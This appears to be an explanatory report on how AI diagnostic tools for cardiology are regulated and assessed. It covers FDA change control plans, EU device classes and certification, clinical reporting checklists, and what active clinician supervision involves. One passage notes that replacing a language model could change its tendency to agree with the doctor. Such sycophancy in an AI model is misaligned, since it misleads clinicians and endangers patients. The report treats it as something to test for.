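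The plan doesn't allow the algorithm to keep learning while hospitals use it. Tempus must train each new version, lock it against further changes and test it before release. Any change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission.

*Heartvue.ai, Innolitics Achieve FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Cardiac MRI Analysis Platform* (Hodson, 2026) also describes such a plan for imaging software that measures heart chambers and blood flow. The maker can improve the software's machine-learning models within agreed limits without a submission for each update.

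This approach would be harder to apply to a language model. A plan could cover adding a new edition of a guideline and include questions to check that the model's answers change where they should. But replacing the underlying model could change every answer at once, along with the model's explanations and its tendency to agree with the doctor. The maker would have to specify in advance a test broad enough to detect all these changes.

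An update approved in advance could meet its overall accuracy limit and still miss more disease on one hospital's ECG machines. Hospitals should therefore ask to see the change control plan and test each update on their own cases before installing it.

### Certification in the European Union

The European Union has no equivalent exemption for software that lets clinicians review its reasoning. Software that its maker intends for diagnosing individual patients generally counts as a medical device. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration in a person's health, and Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A tool for suspected aortic dissection could therefore fall into Class III, which has the strictest requirements.

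A device in any of these classes needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority designates to assess devices. The assessment covers clinical evidence, risk management and the maker's plans for monitoring the device after sale. Prof. Valmed, a language model for clinicians, has a Class IIb certificate.

That certificate lets the company sell Prof. Valmed for its stated purpose, but doesn't show that the tool helps doctors diagnose better. In the rheumatology trial, doctors were faster with Prof. Valmed but no more accurate than with their usual resources. A hospital should read the stated purpose on the certificate and in the instructions, and ask for evidence from cardiac patients. It should also ask which duties under the EU's AI Act apply to the tool, and from what date.

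### What reporting guidelines cover

Reporting guidelines are checklists of what researchers should disclose about a study. They help readers find weaknesses, but following one doesn't make a study sound or a tool legal to sell. Five of them are relevant to different stages of testing a diagnostic language model:

| Guideline | Kind of study | Stage of testing | What a clinician should look for |
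|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | Development or evaluation of a language model for health care | Model alone | The exact model version, prompts and data |
| CHART | Chatbots that give health advice | Model alone | The questions, the date and how researchers judged the answers |
| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy against a reference | Past cases and silent trials | How researchers chose patients and made the reference diagnosis |
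| DECIDE-AI | Early evaluation of decision support in live care | Supervised use | How clinicians used the advice, and any errors or harm |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials of AI | Randomised comparison | The tool's version, how people used its output and an analysis of its errors |

A study may need more than one of these guidelines. For example, a silent trial of a language model could use STARD-AI to report accuracy and TRIPOD-LLM to report the details of the model and prompts. None of the five focuses on routine monitoring after a trial, so a hospital has to decide for itself what to record at that stage.

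Missing details can change how a reader interprets a result. In the Zurich study, for example, a dash stood for GPT-4's sensitivity of zero.

A vendor's certificate or completed reporting checklist doesn't show that its tool benefits patients, because the study behind it may not have measured benefit. Tempus and FDA published detailed results for ECG-PH, but the study used past records, so it couldn't show whether patients lived longer or received treatment sooner. In Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues did compare patients' outcomes in a randomised trial of AI Consult, and found no clear benefit.

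### What cardiology bodies advise

Professional advice can address how clinicians use a tool after a hospital has bought it. The British Society of Echocardiography warns about operators who don't actively supervise AI, but its warning concerns echocardiography and doesn't specifically address using language models for differential diagnosis.

Active supervision means little unless a department defines what it involves. When software measures an echocardiogram, the operator could check each measurement against the images before signing the report. When a language model suggests diagnoses, the clinician could record a diagnosis before seeing the model's list, check each cited finding against the original report, and then look for findings that no diagnosis on the list explains. The department should subtract the time these checks take from its estimate of the time the tool will save.
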